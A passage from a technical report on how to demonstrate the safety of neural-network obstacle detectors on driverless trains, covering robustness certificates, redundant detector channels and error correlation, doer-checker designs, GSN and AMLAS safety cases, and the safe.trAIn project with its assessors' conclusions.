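f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < c

One way to calculate the radius uses the network's Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast its score can change. If the image changes by an amount ‖δ‖, the score changes by at most K‖δ‖. Suppose the network reports an obstacle when its score s(x) is above a threshold t. The answer cannot change until the score has moved all the way to the threshold, so a safe radius is

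c = |s(x) − t| / K

With a score of 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 and K = 1, the radius is 0.4. Engineers can design and train a network to have a small K. Other methods include formal verification and randomised smoothing, whose guarantee holds with a stated probability. Engineers can also attack the network by searching for a small change that alters the answer. If the smallest one they find is 1.1 in size, the true limit for that image is between 0.4 and 1.1.

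These radii are tiny compared with the changes weather makes to an image. The size of a change is usually calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, where each value runs from 0 to 1. A two-megapixel colour image has about 6 million values, so changing each by 0.00016, about a twenty-fourth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image, is enough to reach the radius of 0.4. Light fog might change each value by 0.075, giving a total change of about 184, or 460 times the radius. Engineers can instead add artificial fog to test images and measure the miss rate, but this gives a statistical estimate rather than a guarantee, and the estimate depends on how realistic the fog is.

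A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the network misses an unfamiliar object and scores it 0.1, the formula gives the same radius of 0.4 around the wrong answer.

A large radius can even be dangerous. Suppose a distant person covers 12 pixels, each with three colour values, and their dark clothes differ from the tunnel behind them by 0.1 in each value. Adding the person changes the image by 0.1 × √36 = 0.6. If the network correctly reports a clear track for the empty tunnel with a certified radius of 0.7, the certificate proves that it will miss the person.

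Certificates are more useful against deliberate attacks and sensor noise. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also suggest calculating them during operation and switching to a slower method or a human when the certified radius is too small. This would catch some doubtful detections, but not cases where the network confidently misses an obstacle.

### What explanation methods add

Explanation methods are meant to show why a network gave a particular answer. Grad-CAM, for example, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reproduce a case in which a classifier recognised a train mainly by its bogie, the frame that holds the wheels.

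Such pictures are useful for finding mistakes that a test score doesn't show. If a network detects maintenance workers only by their orange vests, the coloured area will cover the vest and little else. Peleska and colleagues note that UL 4600 suggests counting a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. Under that rule, if 40 of 299 correct detections depended on the vest, those 40 would count as errors and the result would no longer be clean.

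A sensible-looking picture is much weaker evidence. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that an explanation calculated after training represents the model's reasoning and may not match what the model does. They fully trust explanations only for models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees, but these models are generally too simple to recognise people in camera images.

Zeller and Schnitzer nevertheless list explanation methods and robustness tests among the ways to address two concerns in the safe.trAIn safety case, lack of explainability and lack of robustness. They treat unreliability in rare cases as a separate concern, which the project could not show it had resolved. An applicant could therefore have good evidence on explanations and small disturbances but still be unable to show that the network is reliable in fog or with an unfamiliar object.

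Gleirscher and colleagues use explanations to argue that two detectors fail independently. For each test image, an explanation method marks the pixels essential to each detector's answer, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of marks are related. If the marks are related, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the detectors' misses are independent and multiply the two miss probabilities.

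That conclusion does not follow from the test. One detector might rely on a person's head and the other on their legs, yet both could miss someone in dark clothes at a tunnel mouth. Counting how often both detectors miss the same obstacle would be more direct. If each missed 1% of obstacles independently, both would miss only 1 in 10,000. To confirm that rate by the 3/n rule, testers would need about 30,000 obstacles without a joint miss.

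## Redundant channels and independent checkers

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate that six detectors could together meet a target of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour that none of them could meet alone, provided their misses are independent.

### Six weak detectors in one system

Each module in the design has two channels, and each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and software. One channel uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. A small program called a voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and it reports a fault if the channels disagree for long. The module therefore misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it.

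Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the module misses

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

They also assume that an obstacle, or a condition such as dense fog that spoils the images, occurs every 12 hours. One module then fails about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. Their 2023 paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from the paper's inputs and is close to the result for one obstacle a day. Peleska and colleagues give the correct figure in a longer report from December 2023.

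The full system has three modules with different training and software. A second voter brakes the train unless all three modules report a clear track, so an obstacle goes undetected only if all six channels miss it:

1/12 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ misses per hour

| Design | Share of obstacles missed | One miss in about |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 300 hours |
| One module | 0.16% | 7,500 hours |
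| Three modules | 0.0000004% | 330,000 years |

The final result is almost 300 times better than the target, and the error in the single-module rate does not affect it.

The 4% figure is uncertain for the conventional channel. Jaß and Thomas (2025) note in *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* that conventional methods of finding the track work well in individual scenes but poorly when the scene changes as the train moves. If the same is true of obstacle detection, the conventional channel could miss far more than 4%.

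### How many misses the modules can share

Suppose that a fraction β of each module's misses are obstacles that all three modules miss. These shared misses alone occur at a rate of

β × 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

To stay below 10⁻⁷, β must be less than about 0.075%, or one in 1,300 of a module's misses.

| Share of a module's misses common to all three | Misses per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
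| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| 0.075% | 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times higher |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times higher |

The limit depends on how often obstacles appear. If one appears every 770 hours, as in the accident study by Lahneche and colleagues, the modules could share nearly 5% of their misses. That limit is less extreme, but the developer would still have to show that another module detects at least 95% of the obstacles one module misses.

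Bad weather can make all six channels fail together, because they all use cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the sensors to detect it themselves. In dense fog, successive images are identical and contain no clear shapes, while snow or a sandstorm looks like random noise. The train stops if any channel reports the problem.

Fault reporting works when the whole image is useless. When a module misses a person in dark clothes at a tunnel mouth, most of the image is still sharp and changing normally, so no channel reports a fault. If one in 1,000 of a module's misses were of this kind, and the other two modules missed the same people, the system would not meet its target.

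Using different kinds of sensor removes some shared causes of failure. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), low sun may blind a camera while radar continues to measure distances. But a software fault can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them, and a calibration fault can shift the positions that the sensors report. In both cases, each sensor may still appear to be working normally.

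Software can compare the sensors' results to find some of these faults. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) compared six pairs of outputs from a simulated car's camera, lidar, radar and combined detectors. It checked each pair for missed objects, wrong positions and wrong classes, making 18 tests. These tests can reveal that the camera missed a person whom the lidar detected. If every sensor misses the person, the outputs agree and the tests detect no fault.

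### Measured error correlation

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test ...?*, measured how often neural networks make mistakes on the same images. They expressed the result as a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the networks always fail together. For two channels that each miss a share p of obstacles, the share that both miss is

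p² + ρp(1 − p)

In the first experiments, pairs of small networks classified handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the network's structure made almost no difference.

Another experiment imitated different sensors by showing each of five networks the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. This reduced the average correlation to about 0.25. All five networks were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

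Applying these correlations to two channels that each miss 4% gives a rough idea of their effect:

| Correlation | Chance that the second channel misses what the first missed | Obstacles missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 0.16% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.20% |
| 0.25 (different views) | 28% | 1.1% |
| 0.58 (separate training images) | 60% | 2.4% |
| 0.71 (same training images) | 72% | 2.9% |

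Two such channels could have a correlation of up to about 0.22 and still meet the safe.trAIn target of 1%. Redundancy could therefore plausibly meet that target, but reaching 10⁻⁷ per hour requires errors far closer to independent than they were in any of these experiments.

The correlation was highest, close to 1, on the images where the networks were most confident, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. Wrong labels in the test data could explain part of this, because two correct networks would both be marked wrong. But if the pattern also holds for obstacles, a confidence score would give little warning of an obstacle that both networks miss.

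Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training networks to make different mistakes. A strong penalty for shared errors brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

The tasks were far simpler than finding people on a railway, and a camera and a lidar differ more than two views of a digit do. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not apply directly to such sensors. Still, the experiments show that an applicant cannot assume independence just because the networks or their inputs differ.

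### Testing for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues would test independence by comparing the pixels each channel bases its answer on, and Peleska and colleagues keep this test in their later report. The test doesn't establish that the channels miss obstacles independently, and it could also reject good detectors. Two channels that correctly detect a person should both rely on pixels showing that person, so the pixels they use will often be related. Each channel is also right about 96% of the time, so the test draws mostly on correct answers, but the calculation depends on the 4% that are wrong.

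*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether programs written by AI agents fail independently. It uses a test developed by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which compares the number of cases in which two or more programs fail with the number expected if their failures were independent.

If two channels each miss 4% of 10,000 obstacles independently, the expected number of joint misses is 16, with a standard deviation of 4. A count of 40 would be six standard deviations too high and would clearly rule out independence. A count of 16 would be encouraging but would provide little evidence about the three-module system, because each module would have missed only about 16 obstacles, too few to show whether it shares one miss in 1,300 with the others.

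Assuming that the six channels fail independently greatly reduces the testing needed. With that assumption, testers could run about 120 trials without a miss on each channel to show, with 95% confidence overall, that none misses more than 4% of obstacles. Without it, they would have to show that the whole system misses no more than about one obstacle in 830,000, which takes about 2.5 million trials without a miss.

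Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation between two networks takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. For two detectors that each miss 1% of obstacles, measuring the correlation to within 0.01 takes about 38,000 obstacles, while the direct test takes about 30,000.

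A mathematical limit on the correlation could replace some of this testing. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes such limits, even for simple models, as desirable future work.

### More detectors, more false alarms

In the six-channel design, a false detection by any one channel stops the train. If each channel made one false detection every 1,000 hours, the train would stop needlessly about every 170 hours. That rate would cause about six needless stops a day in the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied. Limiting needless stops to one per 10,000 hours would require each channel to make no more than one false detection in 60,000 hours, or in about 2 billion images.

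Independent channels cause more unnecessary stops, because the train stops twice if they mistake different shadows for obstacles but only once if they both mistake the same shadow for one.

A voter can instead require several channels to agree before the train brakes. The table compares three rules for three independent channels, each of which misses 4% of obstacles and makes a false detection in one image in a million. The cameras take ten images a second.

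| Channels needed to trigger braking | Obstacles missed | One needless stop in about |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0064% | 9 hours |
| Any two | 0.47% | 9 million hours |
| All three | 11.5% | Longer than any railway will run |

Both columns of the table depend on the two channels making errors independently, and so does the apparent advantage of requiring them to agree. A shadow that resembles a person could easily fool two networks at once, which would make needless stops far more frequent than in the table.

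A train can also slow down when its detectors disagree. Jaß and Thomas tried this idea for finding the train's own track. They gave the same camera image to three different networks and either combined the answers pixel by pixel or chose the most confident one. They calculated a confidence score for the result and multiplied it by the average overlap between the three answers.

Suppose the combined answer has a confidence of 0.9. If two networks mark the train's own track and the third marks the neighbouring one, the three pairwise overlaps might be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.37, which lowers the confidence to 0.33. Jaß and Thomas set the threshold at 0.56, so the train would slow down or stop.

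This catches cases in which one network chooses the wrong track, but if all three choose the same wrong track, the overlaps and the confidence are both high. Jaß and Thomas trained all three networks on the same images, which led to the highest correlations in the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues. Choosing the most confident network was also unreliable, as it selected the best of the three answers for 57% of the test images and the worst for just over 10%.

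### A conventional program that checks the network

Another approach is to let a network propose an answer and have a conventional program verify it. Engineers call this a doer-checker pair. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) describes one that finds clear track, which the French safety-software company developed for the International Union of Railways. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, explains how it works:

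1. A neural network receives an image from one camera and marks a path of clear track.
2. A conventional program, the safety controller, searches for rails along both sides of that path in an image from a second camera.
3. The controller checks that the rails are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, the standard gauge, and that the curves and slopes are possible for a railway.
4. If the path passes, the controller calculates the distance to its end. Otherwise it reports that no track is clear.

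The train may then travel only at speeds from which it can stop within the reported distance. Because the network has to find clear track, a bad proposal should lead to a needless stop, whereas an ordinary detector creates a danger when it fails to recognise an obstacle.

The network therefore does not need to be very accurate. CLEARSY's network was about 90% accurate after training on 650 images from a train simulation game. CLEARSY argues that safety rests solely on the controller, whose code engineers can specify and check in the usual way. Henon notes that the method works best for problems whose answers are easier to verify than to find.

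The safety argument has to show that the reported distance is never longer than the clear track ahead. This requires correct formulas, correct code and a dependable computer, all of which conventional methods can address. It also requires that any path the controller accepts is clear. Henon argues that this holds because only a clear track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart.

That reason is sound for a car across the track or a tree lying over a rail, because they interrupt the lines. It is weaker for an object between the rails. Suppose a camera is 3 m above the middle of a straight track, and a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide stands midway between the rails, 100 m ahead. The line of sight over the person's head reaches the ground at

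100 × 3 / (3 − 1.7) ≈ 231 m

At that distance, the gap between the rails looks as wide as a 0.62 m object would at 100 m. The person is narrower than that and hides neither rail. A taller person, or one standing further to the side, would hide part of a rail, but a child or someone lying lengthwise between the rails would be easier to miss. If the network wrongly marked the track as clear, the checks Henon describes would accept the path.

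The controller could also check the space between the rails, but it would then have to distinguish a person from sleepers, shadows and puddles, which is the kind of problem that led developers to use neural networks.

Some other dangers also leave both rails visible, including a person beside the track and a branch hanging from the overhead wire. The neighbouring track has the same gauge, so the controller needs other information to determine which track the train will take.

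Range is limited too. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a rail head 7 cm wide covers 1.4 pixels at 100 m and about half a pixel at 250 m. Henon acknowledges accuracy was poor at a distance because the cameras had no zoom. The study was a proof of concept, and Henon says a real system would combine several kinds of sensor.

The second camera adds some protection against faults. If one camera has moved, the path from the first image will not match the rails in the second, and the controller will reject it. A frozen image is harder to detect on straight track, where the rails hardly seem to move, so the controller would need a separate check that each image is new.

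### The SAFEXPLAIN design

SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project with case studies in cars, trains and space, combined several kinds of protection. Its *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a railway design in which deep-learning software detects people and obstacles on the track and near the train doors, and works with conventional safety software to decide what the train should do. The Spanish research centre Ikerlan led the railway work and simulated the detection software's inputs and outputs to avoid buying expensive equipment.

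The project described in CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* developed what it calls safety patterns, which are reusable arrangements of learned components, conventional software and supervision. CORDIS also lists among the results a design for supervising the network while it runs, and reports that another part of the work adds information about the confidence of each prediction.

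Supervision of this kind can catch a doubtful detection, such as a blurred shape with a low confidence score, and the conventional software could then slow the train. If the network misses a person and confidently reports a clear track, supervision cannot catch the error unless another part of the system has independent evidence of the person.

SAFEXPLAIN also developed software that runs AI models redundantly. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain* says the copies differ so that a single hardware fault or wrong prediction is less likely to cause a failure. For example, if each copy receives a slightly altered version of the image, one may detect a person whom another misses only because of an unlucky pattern of pixels. But if the person barely stands out from the tunnel behind them, every copy will probably miss them. The redundancy therefore protects better against computer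 faults than against gaps in the training data.

SAFEXPLAIN also suggests using explanation methods to diagnose faults in redundant systems during operation. For example, the software could treat a detection as less reliable if it is based on pixels far from the reported object. A miss is harder to diagnose this way because there is no reported object to compare with the pixels.

Each added channel, monitor and voter also needs its own requirements, tests and maintenance. Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility presented safe.trAIn's layered safety design at a seminar described in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems* (2025). The project team considered its system-level measures important, although its evaluation of them had been limited. One lesson was to avoid making the overall design too complex.

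### Checks against maps and the train's movement

Thomas and Conrad suggest checking a network's results against information that does not come from its images. Besides digital maps, they list satellite navigation and odometry, which measures how far the train has travelled, for example from the rotation of its wheels. The following checks are possible:

| Check | Problem it can reveal | Obstacle the train can still miss |
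|---|---|---|
| Compare the detected track with the map | The network has chosen the neighbouring track | A person the network has not detected at all |
| Look for a mapped mast at its known distance | Fog, a dirty lens or a misaligned sensor | A person who stands out less than the mast |
| Compare changes in the images with the train's movement | A frozen or delayed image | A person missing from the results for every new image |
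| Compare an object's successive distances with the distance travelled | A wrong distance to a stationary obstacle | An obstacle with no reported distance |

The mast check is particularly useful for calibration. If one mast appears out of place, the map could be wrong, but a similar angular error for every mast suggests that the sensor has turned. Engineers can then correct the fault, which might otherwise cause the system to report a person on the wrong track.

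The distance check compares each distance the detector reports with the distance expected from the previous reading and the train's speed. At 72 km/h, a train travels 20 m each second, so a car stopped 250 m ahead should be 230 m away one second later. If the detector reports 200 m, at least one measurement is wrong. The train should use the shorter distance until the software has resolved the disagreement.

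These checks depend on knowing the train's position. Ordinary satellite navigation can be wrong by several metres, enough to place the train on the neighbouring track. If the detector and the checker use the same wrong position, their results may agree even though both are for the wrong track. Knowing the setting of a switch the train has passed over can help determine which track it is on.

A map can also cause the software to miss an obstacle. If the software ignores any object that matches the position of a mapped signpost, it might ignore a person standing in front of the post. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing size and shape as well as position, and by never using the map to dismiss an object inside the clearance envelope.

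None of these checks can show that an apparently empty stretch of track is clear, because people and fallen trees are not on the map. Suppose a train encounters an obstacle every 770 hours and its detector misses 1% of them. To reach 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, other safeguards would have to catch more than 99% of the obstacles it misses. Map and movement checks could help only when a fault, poor visibility or a wrong position caused the miss. If the network fails to recognise a person in a clear image, the train needs another sensor or detector that does.

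## The safety case: joining the evidence into one argument

Besides presenting good results, an applicant for approval must explain in the safety case how each result supports the claim that the train is safe, and where that support is weak.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw this explanation as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which grew out of research at the University of York in the 1990s. A goal is a claim that is either true or false. A strategy explains how the engineers divide a goal into smaller ones, and context states the conditions in which a goal applies. A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Assumptions and justifications have their own symbols, and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support.

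Written out in words, a short argument for obstacle detection might look like this:

```
Goal 1: Obstacle detection is acceptably safe on this line
  Context: branch line, daylight, at most 40 km/h
  Context: "acceptably safe" means the train fails to brake
           in time for at most 1% of people on the track
  Strategy: consider each step from the camera to the brake

  Goal 2: The network recognises at least 99% of people
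          by the time they are 110 m away
    Solution: 299 test encounters without a miss
    Goal 2.1: The test encounters resemble those on the line
      Solution: comparison with recordings from the line

  Goal 3: The software places at least 99.5% of recognised
          people on the correct track
    Solution: 598 position tests without an error

  Goal 4: The braking request reaches the brakes
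    Solution: ordinary software and hardware test records
```

Going down the diagram, each level answers the question of how the engineers know that the claim above it is true.

A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. Goal 2 allows the network to miss 1% of people, which is the whole allowance in goal 1. If the software also places 0.5% of the recognised people on the wrong track, the train fails to brake for about 1.5% of people (1 − 0.99 × 0.995), so goals 2 to 4 could all be true while goal 1 is false. The diagram also has no goal about a dirty lens, and a reader couldn't tell from the notation that one is missing.

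### AMLAS

Ready-made patterns make such omissions less likely. Hawkins and colleagues at York published a set in 2021 called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). It covers six stages for a learned component: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a GSN pattern that the team fills in with its own claims and evidence.

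To address the hazard of a person at a dark tunnel mouth, the team would first write a requirement for the network, such as recognising 99% of people there at 110 m. It would then argue that the training images include enough tunnel mouths, that the training method suits the task, and that the network meets the requirement on images kept back for verification. In the deployment stage, the team would check that the network still works with the train's own camera and computer.

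AMLAS gives the argument an order, but it is generic and, as *Landscape of AI safety concerns* notes, does not presume any particular weaknesses in the AI. The resulting argument can also be very long. Zeller and Schnitzer cite a 2023 safety case that Borg and colleagues built with AMLAS for a car's pedestrian emergency braking. It was huge even for a very restricted operational design domain (ODD), and it was unclear whether the argument was complete or detailed enough.

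### The five pillars of safe.trAIn

The most thorough attempt to build such an argument for a train is safe.trAIn, a project led by Siemens that ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with 16 partners. In Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain that the project aimed to clarify the procedure using a prototype that detects people and large obstacles, not to produce a complete safety case.

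For the whole detector, the project's partners kept the structure that EN 50129 prescribes for a railway safety case and added material on AI, including a table of the steps needed in each phase of a network's life. For the individual learned components, they drew GSN diagrams. Meller and colleagues acknowledge that the result contains more uncertainty than a conventional safety case and relies on "relative" rather than absolute evidence.

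Five pillars support the argument. The last column of the table applies each one to the tunnel mouth.

| Pillar | Work in the project | Possible contribution at a tunnel mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Processes suited to perception | An ODD, a list of AI weaknesses and failure analyses of four components | Makes the team look for such places and collect images of them |
| Unconventional redundancy | Cameras and lidar, with learned and conventional detectors | Lidar may find a person the camera cannot |
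| Understanding of causes | Experts study why each component gives its answers | May reveal that the network depends on contrast |
| Testing | Real and simulated scenes, for single components and the whole detector | Measures the miss rate there |
| Monitoring in operation | Checks for unfamiliar objects and inconsistent results | May slow the train when the image is doubtful |

The project intended the pillars to make up for one another's weaknesses. If the tests include few tunnel mouths, for example, strong evidence from lidar and monitoring could partly compensate.

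The pillar on causes, the most unusual one, is meant to show that the detector "does the right things for the right reasons". Meller and colleagues consider a complete explanation from image to braking unrealistic, so they ask for explanations of individual components. Siemens Mobility built a person detector with only three layers because such a small network is easier to explain. For the track detector, the project marked the pixels that most influenced the output and calculated how much they overlapped with the real track.

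Another experiment tested whether a network had learned the concepts of a person on the rails and a vehicle on the rails. According to Zeller's keynote of April 2025, both influenced the network's "obstacle" answer, but their scores were identical. The project concluded that the network was responding to something the two kinds of scene had in common. This could be harmless, or the network could be recognising the usual surroundings of an obstacle better than the obstacle itself. The keynote lists one drawback of the method as the lack of clear guidelines for interpreting such scores.

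### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

The first pillar includes the project's main tool for finding gaps, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. A concern is an underlying issue specific to AI that may make a system less safe, such as inaccurate labels. The project took 22 concerns from published research. The argument is that developers who can show they have dealt with every concern have closed the gap between a learned component and conventional software.

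The method has four steps. First, a team of safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts selects the concerns that apply. The team then breaks each concern down into goals for the particular use, since fog matters to a train but not to a robot in a factory. For each goal, it writes requirements that can be verified as either met or not met. Finally, developers take measurements and make corrections during development and operation until every requirement is met.

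Some requirements set a numerical threshold, while others concern the way people work. To deal with inaccurate labels, the example in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* requires annotators to pass a test on the labelling instructions. Otherwise one annotator might mark only the metal rails as track and another the whole track bed. The developers also train two copies of the network, one on accurate labels and one on deliberately damaged labels, and check that the difference in performance stays below a limit. To guard against poor design choices, a suitable requirement is that a set number of independent experts approve the reasons for each choice.

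### Lack of robustness from top to bottom

Lack of robustness means that a network becomes unreliable when conditions change. The published example applies this concern to the project's track detector.

| Goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector does not need to withstand deliberate attacks | A team with safety, AI and railway expertise approves the reasons | A written argument |
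| The detector copes with the difficult conditions in the ODD | P(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i | Tests on images altered to imitate each condition |
| A search has revealed no unknown weaknesses | P(D_search) ≥ v | Tests on images created during the search |

P is a performance score, Dᵢ is the set of test images for one condition and vᵢ is the threshold for that condition. The conditions are sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. Developers imitate difficult light, for instance, by changing the brightness and contrast of real images.

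The project excluded attacks because it judged them extremely unlikely in its risk analysis. A later applicant would have to check that judgement for its own line, because anyone can get onto an open railway and use paint to confuse the network. The exclusion covers only deliberate changes, so a shadow or patch of dirt that happens to confuse the network in the same way still falls under the second goal.

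The suggested score is the overlap between the pixels the network marks as track and the real track, averaged over the images. The example gives every threshold as a symbol, not a number.

Choosing a number is difficult because the score says little about distant track. On a straight, level line, the area that the track beyond a distance d takes up in the image shrinks with the square of d. If the nearest visible track is 10 m away, the share beyond 100 m is

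(10 / 100)² = 1%

A detector that lost all the track beyond 100 m in fog could therefore still score 99%, which would pass almost any threshold. But a train at 40 km/h needs 110 m to stop, and the detector could not tell whether a person at that distance was on the train's own track. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* itself warns that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, and asks the experts to discuss what each result means for the whole system.

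Images with artificial darkness or fog are partly synthetic, so a good score on them supports the second goal only if the network responds to them as it does to real images.

### Which concerns the project could address

Zeller and Schnitzer report the outcome for all 22 concerns.

| Outcome | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Existing measurements and tests can address them | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness; discriminative bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient data representation; poor data splitting |
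| Reviews, documents and defined processes can address them | Inadequate ODD; inadequate performance requirements; insufficient documentation; too little transparency for those involved; untrustworthy data source; missing data understanding; poor design choices |
| Established integration, hardware and field tests can address them | Integration issues; AI-related hardware issues; operational data issues |
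| The project could not show that it had dealt with them | Synthetic data; unreliability in rare cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| The project considered it irrelevant | Concept drift |

The project identified a plausible way to produce evidence for the 17 concerns in the first three rows. Fraunhofer IKS explains that the project had not defined thresholds for its measurements, so it could judge only qualitatively whether they supported the safety goals. A manufacturer would still have to produce the evidence for a real train.

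The four concerns remain open for different reasons. For synthetic data, the project had only a theoretical argument. Rare cases require a way to find them within the ODD, good results on them, and a reliable check for unfamiliar scenes during operation. Uncertainty includes noise in the data, gaps in what the network has learned, and doubt about whether a scene belongs to the ODD. Zeller and Schnitzer say the project did not address this concern, although Meller and colleagues describe fusion software that combined uncertainty estimates from several detectors. Published methods exist for data drift, but nobody had applied them to the train.

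Three of the four concerns, all except synthetic data, require dependable monitoring while the train is running. Monitoring is also meant to compensate for what testing misses. An applicant therefore cannot yet rely on it to make up for limited test results, and improving monitoring would probably strengthen the overall argument more than further refining the 17 other concerns.

### Testing the case against concept drift

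In concept drift, unlike data drift, the right answer changes while the image stays the same. Zeller and Schnitzer rule it out because obstacles will not change significantly over time. Their example is that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train.

This is convincing for a component that only detects whether an image contains a person. New clothes or scooters might cause errors, but that would be data drift, since the correct label would still be "person".

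The reasoning is weaker for a component that decides whether something is dangerous. If a railway raises the speed limit on a line, the rush of air around the train becomes stronger, and someone standing 2 m from the track may now be in danger. The train should then react differently to the same image. Similarly, a lighter train might derail on an object that a heavier one would push aside.

If conventional software applies the danger zone, engineers can change it by editing one number, but if a network has learned the zone from labelled images, they have to relabel the images and retrain the network. A monitor that looks for unusual images would not reveal that the learned zone is out of date, because the images look normal. The project could easily have kept concept drift on its list by requiring a review of the labels whenever the operating rules or the type of train change.

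### What the assessors concluded

The TÜVs, acting as assessors, could not start examining the example case until late in the project because test data were delayed. TÜV Rheinland concluded that the prototype did not detect obstacles well enough in tests for its intended use, and that the safety case was in many respects not yet convincing (Röhrig, 2025, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*). Röhrig still considers the basic method promising if developers apply it more fully and precisely.

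Several parts of the argument failed to persuade the assessors:

- The project had not justified its acceptance criteria and thresholds well enough.
- The value of the pictures showing which pixels influenced a network depended heavily on who interpreted them.
- The tests were too limited to show that they were representative and statistically significant.
- It was unclear whether combining the components made the whole detector better.

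Röhrig suggests that limited resources and data may explain some of these weaknesses. The assessors also found that the project had considered independent detection paths but had not implemented them. That weakens the redundancy pillar, so the assessors had reservations about three of the four pillars that could have compensated for poor monitoring.

TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* adds that the detector did not reach the required range of 600 m. Under the earlier braking assumptions, a 600 m range would let a train travel at about 99 km/h.

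Meller and colleagues give a milder account, reporting that the assessors found the approach plausible and understandable, with the caveat that the prototype was at an early stage. The two accounts agree about the method, but an applicant also needs evidence that the method has produced a safe detector, and the assessors' own reports are clearly negative on this point.

One practical result is an extra section in the technical safety report, which the assessors call "section 2½". Under EN 50129, section 2 of the report covers correct operation and section 3 covers the effects of faults. Missing a person when nothing has broken doesn't fit well in either. Section 2½ covers this kind of uncertainty, especially dangerous errors that testers have found but developers could not correct without causing new ones. Applicants can declare such errors there, but the assessor still has to decide how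 many are acceptable.

### Two other rail methods

Thomas and Conrad describe a different method of organising the argument, which Tonk and colleagues developed in 2023 at Railenium, a French railway research institute. It separates three levels, each with its own engineering activities: the whole train, the systems that contain machine learning, and the learned software.

Zeller and Schnitzer summarise the approach of Roßbach and colleagues (2024) in four parts: describing the railway environment and the ODD in a structured form, generating test cases, evaluating the AI component, and monitoring it during operation. They object that this approach does not show whether the resulting safety case is complete.

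Two faults illustrate how the methods differ. If a misaligned camera makes a correctly recognised person appear to be on the neighbouring track, the learned software has worked correctly and the error belongs to the perception system around it. The three levels give analysts an obvious place to look. If annotators have failed to label people in dark clothes, the Landscape names the problem directly. Analysts using the four pillars would discover it only through poor test results, and would miss it if the test labels had the same gap.

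A team could combine these methods, using the three levels to decide where each claim belongs, the Landscape to look for missing claims about the network, and the four pillars to plan much of the testing and monitoring.

### Can the list of concerns be complete?

The Landscape's conclusion depends on a complete list, and Zeller and Schnitzer accept that such lists may be incomplete. They argue that the list represents the state of the art, is comparable with established ways of identifying hazards, and should grow when a project discovers something new.

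The comparison is partly fair, since no railway can prove that it has listed every hazard. But ordinary railway hazard lists draw on generations of accidents, while the list of AI concerns comes mainly from recent research papers.

The TÜV assessments also raise the question of whether the project's software tools were fit for purpose, which none of the 22 concerns deals with specifically. Röhrig notes that the project did not examine this, and wants it to become a fixed part of the safety argument. TÜV NORD explains that tools matter more here than in conventional development because nobody programs the network's behaviour directly. The behaviour emerges from a training process that the tools carry out, and errors are harder to discover. For example, a faulty program might crop distant people out of both the training and the test images, and the network could then get excellent test scores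 without being tested on distant people.

Even if the list of concerns is complete, some of the goals beneath it can still be missing. For example, a team that breaks robustness down into six conditions may omit a seventh. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* acknowledges this risk, and adds that dealing with the concerns does not give an estimate of the probability of harm. The applicant therefore needs separate evidence that the detector meets its target of missing at most 1% of obstacles.

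### Expert judgement and confidence

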